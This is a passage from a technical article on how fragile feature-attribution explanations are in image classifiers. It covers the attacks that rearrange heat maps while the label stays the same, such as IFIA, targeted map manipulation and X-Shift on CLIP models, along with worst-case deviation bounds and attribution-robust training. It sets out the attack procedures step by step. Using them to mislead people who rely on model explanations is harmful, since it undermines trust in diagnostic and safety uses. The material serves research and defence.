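# Why attribution defences do not guarantee how far an explanation can change

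## Attributions and the attacks that change them

An attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. When the model labels photographs, the features are pixel values, and people usually view the scores as a heat map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who may want to know which part of a pathology image led a model to label it "malignant", and may even use the answer to choose a biopsy site.

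An imperceptible change to an image can rearrange the scores in its attribution map without changing the model's label. Researchers have mostly responded by retraining models until known attacks do less damage, but this does not establish how far an untried attack could still change an explanation.

### From class scores to heat maps

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and returns one score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$. The predicted class $y$ is the one with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores, because the probability of a class also goes up when the scores of the other classes go down.

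The gradient $\nabla f_y(x)$ is the vector of the score's $d$ partial derivatives. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score for class $y$ changes as feature $i$ changes and everything else stays put. The saliency map is simply this gradient:

$$g(x)=\nabla f_y(x)$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each feature. Simonyan and colleagues justified using it by comparison with linear models, where the size of a feature's weight is its importance. Near a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. For colour images, they took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

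Sensitivity is a different thing from contribution, and a second method, input×gradient, tries to get at the latter:

$$g(x)=x\odot\nabla f_y(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In a linear model, the product is exactly what each feature adds to the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the product never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

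Both methods also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ is the standard building block of many image networks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has stopped climbing by $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $a$, often a black image, to the actual input:

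$$g(x)=(x-a)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f_y\big(a+\alpha(x-a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. This is because IG satisfies the completeness axiom, $\sum_i g_i(x)=f_y(x)-f_y(a)$, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. IG thus measures each feature's share of that difference.

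SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages saliency maps over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f_y(x+\eta_j),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

It measures the typical sensitivity in a neighbourhood of $x$, whereas the plain map measures it at a single point. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They also found that the derivatives at one pixel varied widely along a short line between two images that look identical to a person, even though the network labelled every image on the line correctly. They averaged because of this instability, which attackers also exploit.

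None of the four methods is the standard for judging the others. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method makes its own assumptions (IG, for instance, depends on the chosen baseline) and that a heat map means little unless the reader knows them.

### Measuring a perturbation and its effect

A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single feature. For $\delta=(3,-4,0)$, the first is 5 and the second is 4. The two can differ greatly when there are many features. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.55. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows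 this change under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but not under the $\ell_2$ norm.

An allowed perturbation is an input change of at most a fixed size $\varepsilon$, in a stated norm, that keeps the predicted class the same. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, call the condition on the class the label constraint.

There are four common ways to measure how far an attribution has moved from $g=g(x)$ to $g'=g(x+\delta)$. Euclidean distance is $\|g-g'\|_2$. Cosine similarity, $g^\top g'/(\|g\|_2\|g'\|_2)$, depends only on the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Kendall's rank correlation looks only at order:

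$$\tau=\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g'_i-g'_j)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the average over all pairs of features, counting +1 for each pair that keeps its order and −1 for each pair that swaps, so it runs from 1 for an identical ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that stay among the top $k$.

The choice matters more than one might expect. Take an original attribution of $(4,3,2,1)$ and three possible replacements:

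| Perturbed attribution | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Kendall's τ | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 4, 2) | 5.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| (3, 4, 1, 2) | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 100% |
| (4, 2, 3, 1) | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 50% |

The first row is the worst by Euclidean distance, even though the only change was that every score doubled. The second row is the worst by rank correlation, and the third is the worst by top-2 overlap.

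Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show the same on a real image. Three perturbed maps are the same distance from the original in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute differences), yet their rank correlations with it differ drastically. Wang and Kong recommend cosine similarity, which has a usable gradient, unlike Kendall's $\tau$, and prove that the two measures tend to rise together. The theorem is about an expected value and relies on assumptions about how one vector turns into the other, so a high cosine similarity for a particular image does not guarantee a high $\tau$.

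Published values of Kendall's measure also need care because its definition varies. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. The 0.33 in the second row would be 0.67 on that scale.

### The attacks of 2017 and 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem, with $D$ standing for some measure of change in the attribution:

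$$\max_\delta\; D\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

The exact solution of this problem would be the worst-case deviation, the largest change that any allowed perturbation can cause. Their iterative feature importance attack (IFIA) looks for a good solution, with no promise of the best one:

1. Compute the attribution of the original image, take absolute values, and scale them to add up to one. The attack then has to change the relative importance of features, since inflating all the scores together gains nothing.
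2. Choose what to increase. The top-k version drives down the total score of the $k$ features that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre version pushes the heat map's centre of mass as far as it will go. A targeted version gathers score inside a region that the attacker picks.
3. Compute the gradient of that quantity with respect to the image, and move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
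4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat, and at the end return the most changed image among those that the model still puts in the original class.

The label constraint applies only at the fifth step, so steps three and four do not steer the search away from images with a different label.

Step three runs into a difficulty with ReLU networks. The saliency map is already a derivative of the score, so the attack needs a derivative of a derivative. But the score of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Within each piece the gradient is constant, its own derivative is zero, and the search has no direction to follow. All the change in the saliency map happens in jumps at the joins between pieces. The way round this is to swap each ReLU for a smooth stand-in during the search:

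$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

For large $\beta$ this is nearly a ReLU, but its corner is rounded, so it has a second derivative. The attacker finds the perturbation on the smooth copy and tests it on the original network.

In 2017 Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using a small network named SqueezeNet. They tested the saliency map, IG and a third method, DeepLIFT. As a control, they moved each pixel up or down by 8 at random. For all three methods, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The attacks changed the attributions far more, without changing the predicted label of any image. IG was the most resistant of the three methods.

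*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), an early paper on training as a defence, puts numbers on IFIA itself. Against IG on ordinarily trained models, the attack left 8.12 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in place on a set of flower photographs, and 46.61 per cent of the top 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Kendall's $\tau$ ranked the two the other way round, at 0.50 for the flowers and 0.18 for the digits, so which data set suffered more depends on the measure. (The 2017 experiments had used Spearman's rank correlation. The 2019 paper dropped it because on two data sets it stayed high even when the maps looked clearly different.)

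In a purely linear model, a perturbation cannot change the saliency map, because the gradient is the same everywhere. With a single non-linear function on top of a linear one, the perturbation that changes the map most also changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that in deeper networks the direction that most changes the map separates from the one that most changes the prediction, so the map can change a lot while the label stays the same. They concluded that fragility of the attribution and fragility of the prediction can be orthogonal. They attributed the change in the map to the network, which behaves very differently at two nearly identical inputs, because the map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each one.

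IFIA mostly scrambles a map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to replace it with a picture of their choosing. Given a target map $t$, they searched by gradient descent for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|g(x')-t\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term pulls the attribution toward the target, the second keeps the network's whole output close to the original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Softplus again replaced ReLU, and $\beta$ increased from 10 to 100 during most of the searches. In one demonstration, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. In another, it made the heat map spell out a sentence saying the map had been manipulated.

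They tried this on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, including the saliency map, input×gradient and IG. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$, which is stricter than the label constraint requires. Three other networks gave comparable results. However, the formula contains no $\varepsilon$, so the size of the perturbations was measured afterwards rather than limited in advance. They were small and hard to see, but the experiment does not show what an attacker could have achieved under a fixed limit on perturbation size.

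### The same weakness in 2026

All of these models were older image classifiers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, workshop paper, May 2026) attacks vision-language models from the CLIP family, which place images and texts in one vector space and label an image with the closest text. The usual explanation for such a model is a coarse grid showing how similar each patch of the image is to a given text, rather than a gradient. The attack, X-Shift, changes a limited number of pixels to make some patches more similar to an unrelated text such as "ground". Further terms in its objective keep the overall label fixed and the new hot spot sharp.

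X-Shift was tested on three CLIP models (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14) and three data sets (ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO). The shift was measured by intersection over union, which is the number of patches in the top $k$ both before and after the attack, divided by the number in the top $k$ at either time. This gives lower values than top-$k$ overlap, so a score of 0.45 corresponds to an overlap of about 62 per cent. Across the nine combinations, the score ranged from 0.45, for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, to 0.87, for the same model on Flickr30k, so in some settings most of the top patches stayed the same. In a separate test with a budget of 4/255, X-Shift lowered the score to 0.23 on ViT-L/14 and 0.50 on ViT-B/32 without changing the label. Ordinary attacks with 32 times the budget changed the maps more, but they also changed the label.

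Babadi and Karimipour's main evidence that predictions held steady is that no class probability moved by more than 0.004, but in their own comparison ordinary attacks flipped the label with shifts as small as 0.0014. When they removed the part of the objective that targets the explanation, the maps changed slightly more than under the full attack (0.72 against 0.79), although their text claims the opposite. It is therefore unclear which part of the attack changes the maps. There is much better support for the claim that the maps change while the label stays the same, at least in the fixed-budget test, where they recorded directly whether the label had flipped.

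## What a quantitative guarantee must state

A successful attack proves that an explanation can change, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't, because a better search might have succeeded. To rule that out, a guarantee must state an upper bound on how far the explanation can change under any allowed perturbation. Wang and Kong defined such a bound in 2023.

### The worst case as a number

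Start with a trained classifier, an input $x$ and its predicted class $y$. Choose an attribution method $g$ for the score of class $y$, a measure $D$ of how different two attributions are, a norm, and a limit $\varepsilon$. The number $T(\varepsilon;x)$ is an upper bound on the attribution's deviation if

$$D\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\le T(\varepsilon;x)$$

for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ that leaves the predicted class unchanged.

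The number $T$ applies to one input and one trained network, so it must be recomputed for a different photograph or after the network is retrained. "For every" covers random noise, published attacks and attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the perturbation is no larger than $\varepsilon$. This limit excludes many everyday changes. Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees, for example, can change individual pixels greatly. The condition on the class excludes perturbations that flip the label, because the model has then made a different decision to explain.

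Any sufficiently large number satisfies this definition, so if 3 is a valid bound, 300 is too. The smallest valid bound is the worst-case deviation, which is the maximum value in the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues posed for their attack, here with any choice of norm. An attacker has to find a $\delta$ that comes close to this maximum, but a guarantee only requires a number at least as large as the maximum, not the $\delta$ that attains it.

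Wang and Kong also consider the problem without the label constraint, and *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* omits the constraint. Removing it allows more perturbations, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same. A bound proved without the label constraint therefore also holds with it, though it may be looser than necessary.

The definition has an inverse form, which is often handier. Fix a tolerance $\omega$, the largest change in the explanation that would be acceptable, and look for the largest perturbation size that respects it:

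$$\varepsilon^*(\omega;x)=\max\{\varepsilon:\ T(\varepsilon;x)\le\omega\}$$

If the computed $T$ is too high, $\varepsilon^*$ comes out too low, so both errors are conservative. Wang and Kong's version maximises $\varepsilon$ subject to $D\le\omega$ and the two constraints on $\delta$, but omits "for every $\delta$". Without that condition, $\delta=0$ would satisfy the constraints at any $\varepsilon$, so the reader has to assume it.

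### A certain class with an unstable explanation

There are already ways to prove that no small perturbation can change a model's prediction, and one might hope that such a proof also protects the explanation. A small example shows that it does not. Take a model with two features and two classes. Its score for the first class is

$$m(x)=1+0.5\,x_2+\frac{\sin(100\,x_1)}{100}$$

and its score for the second class is always 0, so $m$ is also the margin by which the first class wins. Let the input be $(0,0)$, and allow perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.05. The $x_2$ term can lower the margin by at most 0.025 and the sine term by at most 0.01. The margin therefore stays above 0.96, and the class is certain. In fact the first class wins at every point closer than 1.98.

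The saliency map is the gradient, $\nabla m(x)=(\cos(100\,x_1),\;0.5)$. Moving along the $x_1$ axis changes it as follows:

| $x_1$ | Distance moved | Margin | Saliency map | Cosine with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| π/200 | 0.016 | 1.01 | (0, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| π/100 | 0.031 | 1.00 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.60 |

The last cosine comes from

$$\frac{(1)(-1)+(0.5)(0.5)}{\sqrt{1.25}\cdot\sqrt{1.25}}=\frac{-0.75}{1.25}=-0.6$$

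The class is safe for about 63 times the distance that it takes to reverse the first feature's score. (Someone who plots absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, would notice nothing at $\pi/100$, where the map reads (1, 0.5) again. But they would notice at $\pi/200$, where the first feature has lost its whole score and the second has become the most important.)

The sine wave is very low but steep. A guarantee on the prediction limits how far the score can fall, whereas the saliency map depends on the slope. Replacing 100 with 1,000 in both places makes the wave ten times lower but leaves its slope just as steep. The prediction is then even safer, but the map flips after a tenth of the distance. So there is no general way to convert a guarantee on the prediction into one on the explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and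 Mitoulis, 2026) proves a related result, that two models can pass exactly the same tests of their predictions and still differ in the fidelity of their explanations.

### Lower and upper estimates

The worst case in this example can be computed exactly when $D$ is Euclidean distance. Only the first entry of the map changes, by $1-\cos(100\,x_1)$, which reaches its maximum of 2 at $x_1=\pi/100$. The worst-case deviation for $\varepsilon=0.05$ is therefore 2. Conversely, a tolerance of 0.5 allows perturbations of up to $\arccos(0.5)/100$, or about 0.0105.

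Nobody can read the worst-case change directly off a real network this way, so researchers bound it from below and above. If an attacker tries a single perturbation, $x_1=0.02$, and finds a change of 1.42, the worst case is at least 1.42. If the first entry of the map never changes faster than 100 per unit of $x_1$, it can change by at most $100\times0.05=5$ within a distance of 0.05, so the worst case is at most 5.

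```
0             1.42  2                             5
|-------------|-----|-----------------------------|---->
         attack     worst case                    certificate
```

The gap between the marks narrows when a better search moves the left-hand mark to the right or a better proof moves the right-hand mark to the left. If the marks meet, the worst case is known. An attacker who tried only $x_1=0.004$ would report a reassuringly small change of 0.08, but this is only a lower bound on the largest possible change. For a measure of similarity, such as the cosine, the worst case is the lowest value, so an attack gives an upper bound on it and a certificate gives a lower bound.

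Some published measures have a worst case in their definition but not in the way people compute them. An example is the local Lipschitz constant, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, describe as follows:

$$L(x)=\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the change in the input. Multiplying it by $\varepsilon$ gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case deviation. In the sine example $L$ is about 72, so the bound is 3.6, somewhat better than 5. But the toolkits that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar review compute their robustness measures from noisy copies of the input. The largest ratio among those copies is only a lower bound on $L$, so multiplying it by $\varepsilon$ does not give a guaranteed upper bound on the deviation.

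### What makes a bound useful

Someone who relies on an explanation needs a number that meets six conditions:

- It applies to one input at a time. A doctor looking at one scan gains little from an average over thousands of others. Wang and Kong's complaint about earlier work was that it estimated robustness over whole data sets and could not evaluate an arbitrary image.
- It covers all allowed perturbations, and it comes with the norm, the size $\varepsilon$ and the presence or absence of a label constraint.
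- It names the attribution method and the measure of change. A bound for the saliency map is not a bound for IG on the same model, and a bound on Euclidean distance need not keep the top features in place.
- It is sound, meaning that it is never smaller than the true worst case. A formula that is usually large enough is an estimate, however good its record.
- It is small enough to exclude something. The bound of 5 in the sine example is sound but vacuous, because even the exact reverse of the original map would be only 2.24 away from it. For $\varepsilon=0.004$ the same reasoning gives 0.4. The first feature's score then stays at 0.6 or more, so it keeps its lead over the second feature's 0.5, and that is worth knowing.
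- Its cost is feasible. Trying just ten values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would take $10^{3072}$ evaluations, and would still miss whatever happens between the values tried.

The last three are hard to satisfy together. Wang and Kong point out that under an $\ell_\infty$ limit even a simplified version of the maximisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Extending an $\ell_2$ bound to the $\ell_\infty$ norm is easier, but it multiplies the bound by $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for that small colour image. They warn that for large inputs the result can be true but meaningless.

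The choice of measure makes a large difference on real models too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared attributions for about 70,000 images before and after five everyday changes (rotation, shifting, brightening, noise and JPEG compression). On ImageNet, Grad-CAM, a method that scores coarse regions of an image, had an average rank agreement of 0.97. The intersection over union for its 100 highest-scored values was only 0.31, which corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 48 per cent. IG had a rank agreement of 0.60, but on a correlation scale that they had changed to run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from −1 to 1 it is about 0.21, which is weak, although they describe the order of the features as preserved.

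### Whether a faithful explanation should change

A change in the attribution is not always something to limit. An attribution is supposed to reflect how the model works, so if the model treats two inputs differently, a faithful attribution should differ too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that attacks on attributions do not account for this. An attack keeps the label the same, but the label is very weak evidence of how the model reached it. With two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time.

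Ju and colleagues tested a model whose reasoning is partly visible because one component selects a few words of a text and a classifier receives only those words. The model selected 20 per cent of the words in film reviews and judged whether each review was positive, with 85.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced some words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. By replacing about 10 per cent of the words, they could change the selection completely for 31.8 per cent of the reviews, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. With 20 per cent replaced, the figure rose to 50.5 per cent.

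In those cases the model used different evidence, so an attribution that stayed the same would have been wrong. The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, which have no component that keeps some words and discards the rest. But the experiment shows that a model can use different words to reach the same label.

One response is to be stricter about which inputs count as similar. The minimum is to require that the predicted class stay the same, but not all evaluations include this requirement. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that without it, up to 99 per cent of their comparisons were between maps for different classes. Their figures are not quite consistent, however. They report that the class stayed the same in 63 per cent of cases on ImageNet, averaged over five changes to the input, but the highest rates they give for each change on any data set average only 41 per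 cent. They suggest also requiring the model's confidence to stay about the same, but do not determine what effect this would have.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measures the percentage change in an explanation relative to the change in the model's internal representation or, when the internals are inaccessible, in its output. A large change in the explanation therefore counts for less when the representation or output has also changed a lot.

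Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, build the output into the definition of similarity. For them an input $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if

$$|f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)|\le\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

where $f_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of such inputs. To find them, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They train a new one for every image they want to test, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the real examples and adding terms to the training loss for the score and the class. This takes about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

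Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate and one inaccurate model on each of three data sets, which were handwritten digits (99 and 69 per cent accuracy), small colour photographs (84 and 57) and chest X-rays (95 and 77). OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both models of each pair. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image with its neighbours in the training data, did not, ranking IG last on the accurate photograph model and fourth on the inaccurate one. Kiourti and colleagues take the steady ranking as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method rather than the quality of the model. They also found that SmoothGrad, the second most robust method by their measure, had the lowest fidelity, while IG and input×gradient had low robustness and higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

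The ranking may be steady simply because OSR uses raw Euclidean distance. Attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes, so a method with small scores will tend to look robust on any model. Agarwal and colleagues used percentage changes for this reason.

The output condition is also much weaker in the experiments than in the definition. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large $\kappa$, so that in practice the limit is the point where the class would change. Their illustrations use $\kappa=5$. If the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides the odds of that class by about 148, so the output is hardly the same. As printed, their loss term penalises drops smaller than $\kappa$ and is zero for larger ones, so it pushes the score away from the original and does not limit how far it can drop. They also do not impose the limit $\rho$ during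 generation, relying instead on the copies to keep the images close.

More importantly for a guarantee, OSR is an average. If one similar input in a thousand changes the map by 2 and the rest don't change it, the average is 0.002, but an attacker needs only that one input. The average is also computed from the images a generator produces, so it is not a bound of any kind.

The deviation $T(\varepsilon;x)$ depends on the model, the attribution method and the input together, so a high value does not show whether the model or the method caused it. A low value does not show that the explanation is good either, because the output of a method that gives every feature a score of 1 never changes and explains nothing.

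A stricter definition of similarity still leaves a worst case to bound. Adding the condition $|f_y(x+\delta)-f_y(x)|\le\kappa$ to the maximisation excludes perturbations that change the score by more than $\kappa$, so the maximum cannot rise, and any bound on the original problem still holds. In the sine example, the maximum stays the same even with $\kappa=0$. The score at $(\pi/100,0)$ is exactly 1, as it is at the origin, so the map can still change by 2.

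Real networks can behave similarly. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced heat maps almost at will while the network's whole output barely moved. They also proved a theorem about inputs with exactly the same score, which form a surface. For a softplus network whose gradient stays away from zero, let $n(p)$ be the saliency map at a point $p$, scaled to length 1. Then for two nearby points on the surface

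$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\beta$ is the softplus setting and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. So among inputs with identical scores, the explanation can turn as quickly as the surface bends. The distance along a bent surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance between the same points. In the sine example, the path of equal score from the origin to $(\pi/100,0)$ is about 1.7 times as long. The theorem gives the form of a bound, but without a value for $C$ it does not give a numerical bound for any particular image.

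A change in the map can mislead a reader even when it is faithful to the model. In the sine example, the saliency map is correct at every point, and at the origin it gives the first feature twice the score of the second. Yet within the ball of radius 0.05, the second feature can move the margin by 0.025 in either direction, and the first by only 0.01. The map gives only the slope at each point, so without a bound a reader cannot know how far from that point the ranking holds.

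## How models are trained to keep attributions stable

Most defences against attribution attacks change the model rather than the attribution method. They adapt adversarial training, which protects predictions by attacking the training images at every step and training the model on the perturbed versions. In attribution-robust training, the attack targets the explanation instead of the prediction.

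### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $\ell(x,y;\theta)$, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, gave a general formula for attribution-robust training, which adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big\{\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(g_\theta(x),\,g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big\}$$

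The sum runs over the training images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the stability of the attribution counts against accuracy. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for the perturbation that changes the attribution most.
2. Hold that perturbation fixed and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the whole expression.

If the search found the true maximum, the second term would limit the worst-case deviation of every training image. In practice a few steps of gradient ascent stand in for the maximum, so training lowers an underestimate of it. (Some methods replace the search with intervals that contain every gradient the model can produce, which gives an overestimate.)

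### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

*Robust Attribution Regularization* built its penalty out of IG, but not in the usual way. The function is the loss instead of the class score, and the baseline is the original image instead of a black one:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')=(x'-x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla\ell_y\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

By completeness, the entries of this vector add up to $\ell_y(x')-\ell_y(x)$. They divide the change in the loss among the features. The IG-NORM objective penalises the sum of their absolute values:

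$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\Big]$$

IG-SUM-NORM also trains the model to predict correctly on the perturbed image, with $\beta$ as the weight of the attribution term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

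In the attack step on MNIST, the search started from a random point within 0.3 of the original image, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. It then took 40 steps of size 0.01 to increase the inner expression, pulling back any pixel that left the allowed range. A sum over 10 points on the line between the images approximated the integral. The attack alone needed 400 input gradients per image before each of 100,000 weight updates, and it had to differentiate all of them a second time. The gradient step kept the perturbed image fixed and updated the weights, using 50 points in the sum for accuracy. On the flower photographs, the search used only 7 steps and 5 points.

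Adversarial training for predictions turns out to be a special case. Replace the sum of absolute values in IG-NORM with the plain sum and set $\lambda=1$. Completeness then gives

$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\sum_i\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x,x')=\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\{\ell(x')-\ell(x)\}=\max_{x'}\ell(x')$$

which is the objective that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to protect predictions. It controls attributions only weakly, because changes can cancel. If one feature raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the plain sum is 0 and the penalty disappears, whereas the sum of absolute values is 6.

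*Robust Attribution Regularization* proves that this gap disappears for a one-layer model with a suitable loss, because the two penalties then lead to the same objective. The worst perturbation in such a model pushes every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the entries have the same sign and none cancel. This fits the finding of Ghorbani and colleagues that the two kinds of attack differ only in deeper networks.

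Even the stronger penalty can differ from the change in the explanation that a user would see, because the two integrate along different lines. The user sees IG measured from a black baseline, while the penalty uses IG between the original and perturbed inputs. For example, take $f(x)=x_1x_2$ and move the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG from the baseline $(0,0)$ changes from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but IG between the two inputs is $(0,1)$, which has the same total as that change but different entries.

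A small penalty also does not guarantee a stable saliency map. In the sine example from the previous section, the absolute values of IG between the origin and any point within 0.05 of it sum to at most 0.034, while the first entry of the saliency map changes from 1 to −1.

### What the training achieved in 2019

The experiments covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). The test attack was the top-k version of IFIA, aimed at IG. It ran three times on each image because parallel computation on graphics cards made its results vary, and the score for each image was the lowest of the three rank correlations. The attribution scores cover only images that the model classified correctly.

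| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Mean top-k overlap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.17% | 46.61% | 0.1758 |
| | adversarial | 98.40% | 62.56% | 0.2422 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 72.45% | 0.3111 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 90.86% | 39.01% | 0.4610 |
| | adversarial | 85.73% | 46.12% | 0.6251 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 72.08% | 0.6747 |
| GTSRB | ordinary | 98.57% | 54.16% | 0.6790 |
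| | adversarial | 97.59% | 68.85% | 0.7520 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 74.04% | 0.7684 |
| Flower | ordinary | 86.76% | 8.12% | 0.4978 |
| | adversarial | 83.82% | 55.87% | 0.7784 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 66.33% | 0.7974 |

IG-SUM-NORM raised both attribution scores on every data set. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST, 5.4 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.9 on GTSRB and 4.4 on Flower. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the drop there represents six more misclassified images.

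Plain adversarial training, with no attribution penalty, produced most of the improvement in overlap on three of the four datasets: 62 per cent on MNIST, 74 per cent on GTSRB and 82 per cent on Flower. On Fashion-MNIST it produced only 21 per cent, and the penalty accounted for most of the gain. IG-NORM had higher overlap than adversarial training on all four datasets (71.36 per cent on MNIST and 64.68 per cent on Flower, for instance), but its Kendall's $\tau$ was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST and Flower, even though the paper describes its models as consistently better.

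The optimisation also worked badly. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training became more erratic as depth increased. *Robust Attribution Regularization* suggests that second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures may be unsuitable. So in the models scored in the table, training had not minimised even the attribution changes that its own search could find.

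### Other penalties

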